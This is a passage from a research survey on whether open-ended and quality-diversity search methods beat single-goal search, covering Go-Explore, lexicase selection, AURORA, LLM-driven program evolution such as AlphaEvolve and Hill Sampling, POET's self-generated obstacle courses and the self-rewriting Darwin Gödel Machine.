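| Go-Explore, cells from the shrunken screen | 43,763 | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, cells from knowledge of the game | 666,474 | 1,731,645 |

The 2020 paper gives 4,753 as the average human score, 11,618 as the best earlier result from a program under the same rules, and 1.2 million as the human world record. In 2019 the best single run had already passed 18 million. One searcher with one goal achieved this, and the only variety was in the states it kept.

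They also fit the lesson of the 20-bit puzzle. The archive with general-purpose cells scored almost four times as much as the best earlier program, and cells based on knowledge of the game multiplied that score by about 40. The cells don't account for all of the second gain, because the 2020 version also used knowledge of the map to choose which state to explore next.

Being able to save and restore the game gave Go-Explore a real advantage, but it wasn't enough by itself. According to the 2019 paper, a standard planning method that could also work directly inside the game's emulator scored 0. In environments that can't be restored, Go-Explore needs another way to return to earlier states.

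In a test with a simulated robot arm, good descriptors were not enough without an archive of states that the search could return to and continue from. The arm had to pick up an object and place it on a particular shelf, and it got a reward only for success. Go-Explore reliably found ways to do this for all four shelves. A comparison program used the same cells, but only to calculate a bonus reward for reaching rarely visited ones. It trained for a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore, and never placed the object.

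### Splitting the objective instead

To keep an archive of different solutions, someone has to define what counts as different. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) tried to avoid this requirement by splitting the objective into parts. A total score can hide differences between solutions. For example, two robots may both end up ten metres from the exit, although one made all its progress in the first corridor and the other in the last.

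They chose parents by *lexicase selection*, which works as follows:

1. Give every candidate a separate score for each part of the task.
2. Put the parts in a random order.
3. Keep only the candidates that do best on the first part. Among these, keep only those that do best on the second part, and continue until one candidate is left or the parts run out.
4. Use the winner as a parent, then shuffle the parts again to choose the next one.

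A candidate with a poor total score can still become a parent if it is the best at a part that happens to come first. The method tends to keep different kinds of specialists, even though it never measures how much candidates differ.

The comparison with MAP-Elites covered three tasks. Each method had the same number of evaluations and the same mutations, and each ran ten times.

The first task was the knight's tour, where a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the first illegal move or repeated square. This score is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may have to change almost completely to include it. Lexicase selection used separate counts of the squares visited in each of 4, 16 or 64 regions of the board. MAP-Elites used the total count, with the knight's final square as the descriptor. With 16 or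 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. But the final square may have been a poor descriptor, since every method had filled all the cells from the start, leaving no new ones to fill.

The second task was a deceptive maze. Lexicase selection used a separate score for the robot's progress towards the exit in each region of the maze, while MAP-Elites used the robot's total progress and the place where it stopped. Search using only total progress failed. Lexicase selection with several regional scores solved the maze. MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of solutions, also solved it, but more slowly, so the result doesn't show that archives fail on deceptive problems.

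In the third task, robots had to reach as many parts of a maze as possible while using little energy. Lexicase selection with 64 regions covered the maze better than MAP-Elites. But the advantage depended on splitting the score by place, which is close to specifying what kind of variety to look for. When Boldi and colleagues split the score by stages of the run instead, the method still did well in the deceptive maze, but it explored less reliably.

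The methods did not receive the same information. With 64 regions, lexicase selection had 64 numbers about each candidate, whereas MAP-Elites had a total and a position. In a companion paper, Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, explain how to make such a comparison fair:

1. Train a neural network to compress a full record of each candidate's behaviour into a few numbers.
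2. Give these numbers to MAP-Elites as descriptors, along with the true score.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted numbers add up approximately to the true score.
4. Give the weighted numbers to the other method as its separate objectives.

Both methods then start from the same information. Boldi and Spector also argue that earlier studies used too weak a baseline when they compared quality-diversity with search on a single total. But their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. They also assume that a weighted sum of behavioural features can stand in for the score, which may not be true in a deceptive problem.

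Splitting the objective also has limits. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) cites work in which lexicase selection failed when the parts contradicted each other and there were too many of them for the population size. The title *Objectives Are All You Need* is also stronger than its experiments support. The method still uses a population of candidates and succeeds because it keeps them varied, though it removes the need to define variety in advance.

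Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, take the idea further and turn quality-diversity itself into an objective. They scatter a large number of target points, such as 10,000, across the range of possible descriptors. They then look for a much smaller set of solutions, x₁ to x_K, that serves all the targets well. In one version, the program maximizes

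Σₘ maxₖ f(xₖ) × exp(−‖bₘ − b(xₖ)‖² / γ²),

where f is the quality of a solution, b(xₖ) is its descriptor, bₘ is a target point, and γ sets how far a solution's influence reaches. For each target, only the best solution counts. A second copy of a good solution therefore adds nothing to the total, and a decent solution in a neglected region adds a lot. Lin and colleagues report that the approach performs about as well as leading quality-diversity methods.

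This makes the contrast between an optimizer and a diverse archive look less fundamental. An optimizer can pursue diversity if its objective applies to the whole set of solutions instead of to each one separately, although someone still has to choose b.

### Programs that find their own descriptors

Researchers have been trying to automate that choice for several years. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) introduced a method, which became known as AURORA, that let robots discover what they could do without any description of their bodies or surroundings. According to *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025), AURORA records what happens while each solution runs and trains an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses the record into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. Those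 numbers serve as the descriptors. The program retrains the network as the search goes on, which can change the descriptors of solutions already in the archive.

Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, tested whether learned descriptors can let a search overcome deception. They also made two changes to AURORA. One trains its network to place solutions with similar scores close together. The other periodically deletes most of the archive, keeping the best solution and a random 5% of the rest, so that poor early solutions don't permanently determine what the network treats as different. They ran each method 20 times, with a million evaluations per run for the evolutionary methods. The table gives each method's median best score. In the two mazes, the best possible score is 0.

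| Task | Evolution on the score alone | Reinforcement learning | MAP-Elites, hand-made descriptors | Modified AURORA, learned descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, wheeled robot | −12.11 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Maze, four-legged robot | −15.82 | −15.87 | −3.83 | −3.16 |
| Running, "HalfCheetah" | 4,722 | 5,037 | 6,713 | 6,951 |
| Walking, "Walker" | 1,345 | 3,275 | 3,809 | 5,115 |

The learned descriptors matched the hand-made ones in the mazes and beat them in the two races for speed. In every task except the first, both archive methods also used gradient estimates to improve their mutations. The wheeled robot needed more evaluations to solve its maze with learned descriptors. The original AURORA took 1.5 times as many as MAP-Elites, and the modified version took three times as many. Training the network also takes computing time, which these counts don't include.

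In the same maze, Coiffard and colleagues tested MAP-Elites with three hand-made descriptors. It solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations when it sorted robots by position, but needed about 900,000 when it used the average readings of the robot's laser rangefinders. It did not solve the maze when it used how often the robot bumped into things. AURORA used only the robot's laser and bumper readings, but it took them in sequence, at 50 moments of each run, and did much better than MAP-Elites did with either of the two sensor-based descriptors. AURORA could find the useful differences in the sensor data without being given the robot's position.

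Other projects automate the choice differently. *AutoQD* (2025) compares robots by how often each one gets into each situation and takes each action there, then reduces these patterns to a few descriptors. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns both the descriptors and the division into cells. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model writes the program that computes the descriptors. The model is prompted to pick four moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and to extract from them the information that would reveal different approaches to the task.

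So a person who already understands the problem doesn't have to specify which differences matter. But people still decided what the program records, and a learned descriptor can pick out differences only in those records. In most of these tests, people also supplied a fixed score.

### What one program can imitate

A general reason to expect that one searcher can match a population is that one program can run any procedure that a population can. Suppose a hundred agents work on a problem. Each has its own memory and its own rule for deciding what to do next, and they send each other messages. A single program can store all hundred memories. It works out what the first agent would do, updates that agent's memory, and moves on to the second. After the hundredth, it delivers the messages and starts again. If it uses the same rules and random numbers as the agents, it will try the same candidates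 and make the same discoveries.

MAP-Elites is a small working example. Mouret and Clune note that its archive can be seen as the population of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and that a program can evaluate the candidates one at a time or send them in batches to a network of computers.

This simulation argument proves that a single program can make any discovery a population of agents can, provided that a computer can carry out the agents' rules and the program has enough memory and access to the same experiments. A population can also imitate a single searcher by letting one member do all the work, so the argument doesn't show which arrangement is better.

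It also doesn't support the idea that a searcher can do without variety, because the imitation still contains a hundred separate memories. If a programmer merged them to save space, the procedure would be different and might fall into a trap that the original avoided.

The argument leaves open how much time and how many trials a single searcher needs. A machine as fast as one agent takes a hundred times as long to imitate a hundred of them. But it may need fewer trials, because it can see the result of each one before choosing the next, whereas agents working simultaneously have to choose without knowing what the others are about to find. The single searcher could always ignore this extra information, so the best sequential procedure never needs more trials than the best parallel one. However, if each trial is a laboratory experiment that takes six months, a hundred of them in sequence take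 50 years.

Inside one program, any part of the search can easily read the full record of any other part. Separate agents have to summarize what they know, and a chemist can't put twenty years of experience into a report. But separate agents are shielded from each other's mistakes until they talk, while in a single program somebody has to design that separation and decide when to lift it.

Finally, a program can imitate only agents whose rules it has. If all hundred are copies of one model, the imitation will miss whatever the model misses, however much computing power it has. A program that sorts the 20-bit strings by their first bit stays stuck even on a thousand computers, and a thousand agents who all sorted them that way would be stuck too. To get out, at least one of them would need a new way of telling strings apart, and the simulation argument does not explain where that would come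 from.

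## When the goal is a fixed score, does diversity still help language models search?

The best-known systems that search with language models have archives and separate populations. An archive of varied solutions might be unnecessary, though, at least when the score is fixed and a computer can check it. A search that flips random bits has to cross a trap in small steps, but a language model can rewrite a whole program at once, using methods it learned from human code and mathematics.

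### How AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve work

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that uses language models to discover algorithms. It searches for programs that produce answers, not for the answers themselves. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii have the largest possible sum. A candidate program outputs the centres and radii, and an evaluator checks that no circles overlap, then adds up the radii.

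Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, describe the process:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt with its score and a few other past programs.
3. A language model replies with edits to the parent.
4. The system runs the edited program, and the evaluator scores the result.
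5. The new program goes into the database, which favours programs that score well or differ from the rest. The loop then repeats from step 2.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques for balancing variety and score in AlphaEvolve's program database. MAP-Elites can keep a variety of solutions by sorting programs by features such as length and complexity. *Islands*, which are separate populations that evolve side by side and only occasionally exchange programs, can keep the lines of search varied.

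AlphaEvolve raised the best known total for the circles from 2.634 to 2.63586. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has also deployed some of the system's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, built an open-source system that aims to reach good programs in fewer attempts. It preserves variety in several ways:

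- **Choice of parents.** One of its rules multiplies a weight based on the program's score by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring the program already has. A program with nine offspring is therefore a tenth as likely to become a parent as an equally good program with none.
- **Islands.** Programs can migrate between islands, but each island's best program stays at home, so a single winner can't take over everywhere.
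- **A novelty filter.** The system measures how similar new code is to the programs on its island. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is different enough to be worth running.
- **Several models.** The system draws on a pool of language models and sends more requests to those whose edits have raised the score most.

ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 on the circle problem after only 150 programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands.

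A system's success doesn't show which of these parts it needs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another system with islands, which outperformed both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems at matched budgets. But that result only compares elaborate systems with one another, and researchers have to compare them with a much simpler method to find out whether the added parts help.

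### Simple baselines for twenty dollars

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, and all three used prompts with little expert advice.

*Independent sampling* repeatedly asks the model for a program from scratch and keeps the best one. *Sequential conditioned sampling* generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompt, and repeats this for a few generations. Neither method favors high-scoring parents.

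| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
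| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances between points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so another run could change some of these results. Overall, ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling seem to have done about equally well. AlphaEvolve is in the table only for reference, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert help. Its lead on the kissing number (the number of equal spheres that can touch one central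 sphere) shows that $20 of simple sampling doesn't always come close to AlphaEvolve's results.

The simple methods also did well elsewhere. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, each of them beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

These results are evidence against elaborate ways of managing variety, but not against variety itself. Independent sampling never narrows to one promising program, so it explores as widely as its model allows. The cases where it tied with ShinkaEvolve therefore don't show whether a search could do well by following only its best result.

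The study also found that expert advice can make a search look more efficient than it is. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem suggests varying the sizes of the circles, placing some at the corners and using particular optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

### Keeping only the best program

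Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a search that does follow only its best result. Let xₜ be the best program at round t and rₜ* its score. The model writes N edits of xₜ, and the evaluator scores them all. If y is the best edit and r is its score, the update rule is:

- if r ≥ rₜ*, then xₜ₊₁ = y and rₜ₊₁* = r;
- otherwise, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ and rₜ₊₁* = rₜ*.

The search discards everything else. It accepts ties so it can drift between equally good programs. In the main experiments, N was 64 or 512.

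Beck and colleagues used circle packing and two other problems. In one, the aim is to find a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences between its members but few distinct sums. The other is Erdős' minimum overlap problem, in which the solver splits the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B. For each k, the solver counts the pairs in which a number from A exceeds a number from B by exactly k. The aim is to choose the split that makes the largest of these counts as small as possible relative to n.

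| Problem | Better | Model | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Programs written before the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | gpt-oss-20b | 2.635983 | 2.635863 | 7,168 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1,024 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 35,840 |

The circle packing result was a record among published methods, but it beat ThetaEvolve's by less than a hundred-millionth. So many methods now reach 2.63598 that the problem is no longer much use for comparing them.

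On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues put back the kinds of machinery that Hill Sampling leaves out. They tried:

- an archive of the highest-scoring programs, with the edits divided among them;
- the same archive plus randomly chosen past programs;
- the same archive plus the past programs least similar to those already selected;
- several good programs together in one prompt;
- 64 subpopulations that each evolved alone for four steps before merging.

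None of these did better than plain Hill Sampling, and all of them lowered the average result.

This is the most direct evidence that a search for a fixed score can do without an archive, but it covers a single problem. Beck and colleagues chose the Erdős problem for these tests because it needed the fewest rounds of improvement. An archive has little chance to help on such a problem, because its purpose is to keep solutions that become useful much later. The main comparisons also used only three runs per method. They used a different model for each problem, so we can't tell how much the results depend on the match between model and problem.

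Hill Sampling's weak result on sets probably had another cause, since every other method Beck and colleagues tried reached the same top score. The starting program considered only whole numbers below 250, but the best known sets may contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run, they removed the starting program, described the known solution in the prompt and switched to gpt-oss-20b, and the result rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. They added the hint and changed the model at the same time, so either could be responsible.

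### Why a greedy search can succeed here

Whether a greedy search like Hill Sampling gets stuck depends on how often its edits beat the current best program. If each edit does so with probability p, the chance that at least one edit in a round of N will is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 512 edits, this chance is 92% if p is 1 in 200, but only 0.05% if p is 1 in a million.

In the 20-bit puzzle from the previous section, a search stuck in the trap has p = 0 if it flips one bit at a time, and p of about 1 in 10²⁶ if each bit flips with probability 1/20. But suppose a model has seen similar puzzles and generates the all-ones string once in a thousand attempts. A greedy search using this model would escape after about a thousand attempts, without an archive.

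The model's random choice of words supplies the variety. Each request can produce a different program, and the search needs only one to be better. Beck and colleagues found some support for this when they compared ordinary random sampling with random changes to the model's internal weights. On the Erdős problem, always choosing the most likely next word produced the best average score, but ordinary random sampling produced the best single program.

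Stronger evidence comes from changing the model. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared how models of different sizes approached circle packing under the same greedy search. Qwen2.5-3B kept adjusting the layout and tended to stall at a score of about 0.73. Qwen3-4B designed better rows and hexagonal patterns but usually stalled near 0.95. The larger gpt-oss-20b often scored higher by splitting the problem in two. Its programs calculated the best radii for a given set of centres, then searched for better centres. Since the search rule was the same, the difference came from the kinds of program each model could produce.

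*Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved a model's suggestions by training it on edits that had raised scores in earlier searches. The edits came from a much larger model working on many different tasks. Training improved Qwen3-8B's result on the Erdős problem from 0.4036 to 0.3812. That gain of 0.0224 is over a hundred times the gap between ShinkaEvolve and the simple baselines in the $20 comparison, although the experiments used different budgets and models.

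Large jumps are only part of the explanation, because many of the winning programs contain a varied search of their own. ShinkaEvolve's circle program uses *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a local optimum. The programs from gpt-oss-20b also use annealing, along with random restarts. So even when the outer search is greedy, the system can still rely on exploration, which happens while the program runs and isn't recorded in the archive.

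A simpler possibility is that these problems contain few serious traps. Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes to be deceptive, but nobody has shown that circle packing is deceptive for a language model that edits programs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model a problem with a known trap and an unfamiliar solution, then checking whether greedy search still succeeds.

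Gupta and colleagues did find one case that looks like a trap. They ran gpt-oss-20b 30 times on the second autocorrelation inequality with the same greedy method and starting program, and the runs split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group. Programs in the low group typically adjusted their answers in small steps. To reach the high group, the model usually had to make a larger change, such as using much bigger steps or a different starting shape.

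Restarting the search several times is an easy remedy. Given the reported numbers, at least 14 of the 30 runs must have ended in the high group. If each new run has a 14 in 30 chance of ending there, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (16/30)⁵, or about 96%. This method needs no archive, but it still relies on five separate searches rather than one.

### Thirty ways to organize a search

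In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested 30 *harnesses*, sets of rules for deciding which past programs a model should work from and how to spend the budget. They tested them on 12 combinations of three problems and four models, collecting over 3.1 million model responses. The baseline was a greedy search almost identical to Hill Sampling. They ran each harness five times per combination and compared its best result with the best of five greedy runs at the same number of responses.

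Keeping the top 10, 20 or 30 programs instead of only the best produced no significant improvement in any of the 12 combinations. The highest-ranked harness usually edited the best program but picked a random past program 20% of the time. In 91% of simulated comparisons, it beat the greedy baseline in most of the 12 combinations. But with 30 methods tested, some will look good by chance, and after a correction for this, the result was far from significant (p = 0.68). The full OpenEvolve design, with MAP-Elites and islands, ranked last, beating the baseline in most combinations in only 3% of comparisons.

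So no harness was reliably better than greedy search across the whole set, but some did better with particular models and problems, and the best choice varied with both. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried a mixture. They started 12 runs with different harnesses and kept the best five after a quarter of the run, the best two after half, and the best one after three-quarters. This adds up to the equivalent of five complete runs.

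| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen harness, five runs | 82.49 |
| Greedy search, five runs | 84.35 |
| Five different harnesses, one run each | 84.54 |
| Twelve different harnesses, gradually cut to one | 85.75 |

Mixing search methods added almost nothing over greedy search until the program could also drop weak runs. About 87% of the mixture's gain over greedy search came from one problem, Heilbronn triangles, where the task is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On that problem, the mixture raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 24.5 to 35.1 but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 56.1 to 52.4. It made hardly any difference on the other two problems.

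Even the greedy baseline in this experiment had five independent runs. The comparison shows that a search can do well without an archive in each run, but not that one long greedy run would match five shorter ones.

### Longer searches and a model that learns

Gupta and colleagues' runs were short, at 160 to 1,600 responses each, whereas Beck and colleagues' standard budget on the Erdős problem was 5,120. Archives may need longer runs to become useful.

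Wang and colleagues tested this possibility with a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, using databases that could hold 70, 1,000 or 10,000 programs. Up to about 20,000 generated programs, the search with the smallest database could progress faster because it returned to its best programs more often. After that, it improved very little, while searches with the larger databases kept finding better programs. This happened on both circle packing and a problem about matrices. The larger databases also had more islands and bigger elite archives, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

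The result is consistent with the success of greedy search in shorter runs, but it doesn't prove that long searches need an archive. Hill Sampling was still improving on the Erdős problem after more than 35,000 programs, though it used a much stronger model, which may take longer to run out of useful edits.

ThetaEvolve is a simplified version of AlphaEvolve with one model and a database of up to 10,000 programs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it beat AlphaEvolve's original result on circle packing. The system can also train the model during the search to make high-scoring edits more likely. Training improved the results on all four main problems. But when Wang and colleagues made the model start from the original program every time, training did worse than searching with the database but without training.

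Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed a method specifically for this kind of training. *TTT-Discover* takes one model, trains it on one problem, and keeps the best solution it finds along the way. Training usually raises a model's average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent result. For each starting solution s, TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

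log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the score of the model's attempt, E is the average over attempts from s, and β controls how strongly the objective favours the highest scores.

Suppose a safe approach always scores 1, while a risky one scores 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. With β = 1, the objective gives the safe approach 1 and the risky one log(0.9 + 0.1e²) ≈ 0.49. With β = 5, the values are 5 and log(0.9 + 0.1e¹⁰) ≈ 7.7, so training favours the risky approach. TTT-Discover adjusts β during training, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one rewards late improvements too little.

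Each run produced 25,600 attempts with the open model gpt-oss-120b and cost about $500. TTT-Discover lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380876, below the results of AlphaEvolve and Hill Sampling. It also wrote a program for a standard operation in protein-structure software. The program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. On the second autocorrelation inequality, however, TTT-Discover reached 0.959, short of AlphaEvolve's later result of 0.961.

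One model with one goal achieved all this, but the method still relies on a store of past solutions. To choose where the next attempts should start, it gives each stored solution s the value

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best score reached from s, P(s) is higher for solutions that rank well, T is the total number of expansions so far, and n(s) is the number of times the search has built on s or its descendants. The constant c sets how much the search explores. A good solution that the search has rarely built on can therefore overtake one that it has built on many times.

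Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. They measured the best running time each version reached on the protein-software task.

| What training favours | Where attempts start | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| The highest scores | Stored solutions, chosen by the formula | 1,203 |
| The highest scores | Stored solutions, chosen greedily with 10% exploration | 1,329 |
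| The average score | Stored solutions, chosen by the formula | 1,986 |
| No training | Stored solutions, chosen by the formula | 2,061 |
| The highest scores | From scratch every time | 5,274 |
| No training | From scratch every time | 5,352 |

Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier solutions mattered far more, and choosing among them mostly greedily worked nearly as well as the full method. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that an early lucky program helped the greedy version, and that a lack of exploration caused more trouble in their early experiments on other tasks. The table therefore strongly supports keeping earlier solutions, but offers weaker evidence that they need to be varied.

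Their other comparisons suggest the same. With the same model and number of attempts, OpenEvolve beat independent sampling on both autocorrelation inequalities, even though a length limit cut off many of its responses. Independent sampling won on the Erdős problem. Building on earlier programs may therefore help more at this budget than in the $20 comparison, though the benefit still depends on the problem.

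### A better version of the problem

In Gideoni and colleagues' study, changing the problem itself was the most effective change. In the uncertainty inequality problem, the goal is to find the lowest possible bound on a mathematical constant. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines all lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but no further.

Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimize and to cover a wider class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement the searches had made with the old one. The identical results suggest that every method had already reached the old formulation's limit. If so, no choice of parents or islands could have produced that gain under the old formulation.

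People did the rewriting. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and finding scores that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what to ask for only after seeing the first results.

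## What changes when the problems themselves must be discovered?

The experts who spent months working out what to ask AlphaEvolve were deciding which problems deserved an answer. Once they had posed a problem, AlphaEvolve only had to find an answer that scored well. A searcher can be excellent at finding such answers and still be hopeless at choosing problems.

Suppose we want a program to choose its own problems, and we score its choices with a fixed rule. If the rule rewards the share of problems the program solves, the program will pose trivial ones. If it rewards difficulty, the program will pose problems nobody can solve. Medium difficulty is a better target, but the program could then produce arbitrary puzzles forever, such as finding a prime number whose digits contain a particular telephone number. These puzzles would take some work to solve but wouldn't lead to further discoveries.

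A problem's value also depends on what people already know. The first proof of a theorem may be worth a great deal, but an identical second proof is worth nothing. A question that seems idle can become important when another field finds a use for the answer. A score can reflect these changes only if it depends on past work, as it does in novelty search. But novelty search did poorly in the maze without outer walls, because most of the new places there were useless. So the score must also distinguish the new problems that matter from those that don't.

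A search with a fixed score can still reach unfamiliar designs. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) combine a language model that proposes designs with a statistical model that predicts each design's score and how uncertain that prediction is. They use "discovery" only for introducing designs that the search could not previously express, reach or model. For example, proposing a new family of antibodies counts as discovery, but testing another member of a familiar family is exploration.

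After 200 evaluations, the method had found antibody designs with 18.2% lower binding energy (lower is better) than those the language model found without the statistical model. But people chose binding energy as the goal. Yu and colleagues say their definition leaves out discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the evaluation procedure or the objective, which are the cases in which someone has to find the problem first.

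### How POET invents its own problems

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built a program that creates problems while it learns to solve them. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A small neural network controls the robot, which earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and heavy motor use, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points.

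POET starts with one flat course and one untrained network, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick courses whose networks already score at least 200, and make copies of them with random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. Try a network on each new course. Discard the course if the score is below 50, which means it is too hard for now, or above 300, which means it is too easy.
3. Add some of the remaining courses, giving priority to those that differ most from earlier ones, and pair each with its own network. If there are now too many courses (more than 20 in the main runs), remove the oldest.
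4. Train each network on its own course. Each training step tests 512 random variations of the network's weights and moves the weights towards the variations that scored higher.
5. At regular intervals, try every network on the other courses. If a visiting network beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

In one run, the network on the flat course learned to move forward on its knees. The program copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. The program then tried the standing network back on the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one. With further training it reached 349 points, whereas the kneeling network reached only 309 when Wang and colleagues left it to train by itself.

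Wang and colleagues then tested whether simpler methods could solve the courses that POET had solved. They trained new networks directly on five of the courses, with five attempts per course and up to 16,000 training steps per attempt. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The networks had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, because trying to cross it risked the 100-point penalty. This is the same kind of deception as in the mazes, and testing 512 variations at every step did not prevent it.

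The POET paper also tested a curriculum, in which a single network started on flat ground and trained on progressively harder courses leading to one of POET's own. The network often solved the easiest class of POET's courses but not the two harder classes. The curriculum could only keep or increase the size of each obstacle, so the network never trained on a different kind of course along the way.

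Both comparisons favour POET because the targets were courses it had already reached, just as the Skull from Picbreeder was an image that open-ended search had already found. Nobody tested whether POET could reach a course chosen beforehand. The budgets in the curriculum comparison were also only partly equal. The curriculum got as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of ancestors leading to the solution, but POET had been training networks on other courses at the same time. However, a single POET run solved many courses, so it would be unfair to count all of its training steps towards one of them.

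Switching off step 5 gave a better test of what the population contributed. POET still had many different courses, each with its own network, but the networks could no longer move between courses. In three such runs, it solved no courses in the hardest class. In the normal runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 checks per run had led to a replacement. The separate searches therefore had to exchange what they found, as in the MAP-Elites experiment where a shared archive beat a separate search for each cell.

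These results are from 2019 and involve one training method and very small networks, so they don't show that a modern learner would get stuck on the same courses. POET was also limited in the courses it could create. Each course is a short list of numbers describing stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness, and every number has a maximum. The program can combine these features in new ways, but it can't invent a new kind of obstacle, such as a ladder. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up by the same team, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimization.

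POET trains each network on a different course, so its diversity lies mainly in its goals. But every course rewards walking efficiently without falling, and one program manages everything. POET is evidence that a search can benefit from many goals, but not that each goal needs an independent agent.

### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its own results on a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The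 system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely to, but every agent keeps some chance. The language model stays the same, so all the improvement comes from the tools and procedures around it. For example, later agents could view part of a file instead of the whole file, or make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

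The main benchmark was SWE-bench, in which an agent has to change existing software to carry out an instruction. The other, Polyglot, has tasks in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds and compared it with versions that lacked one part:

| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
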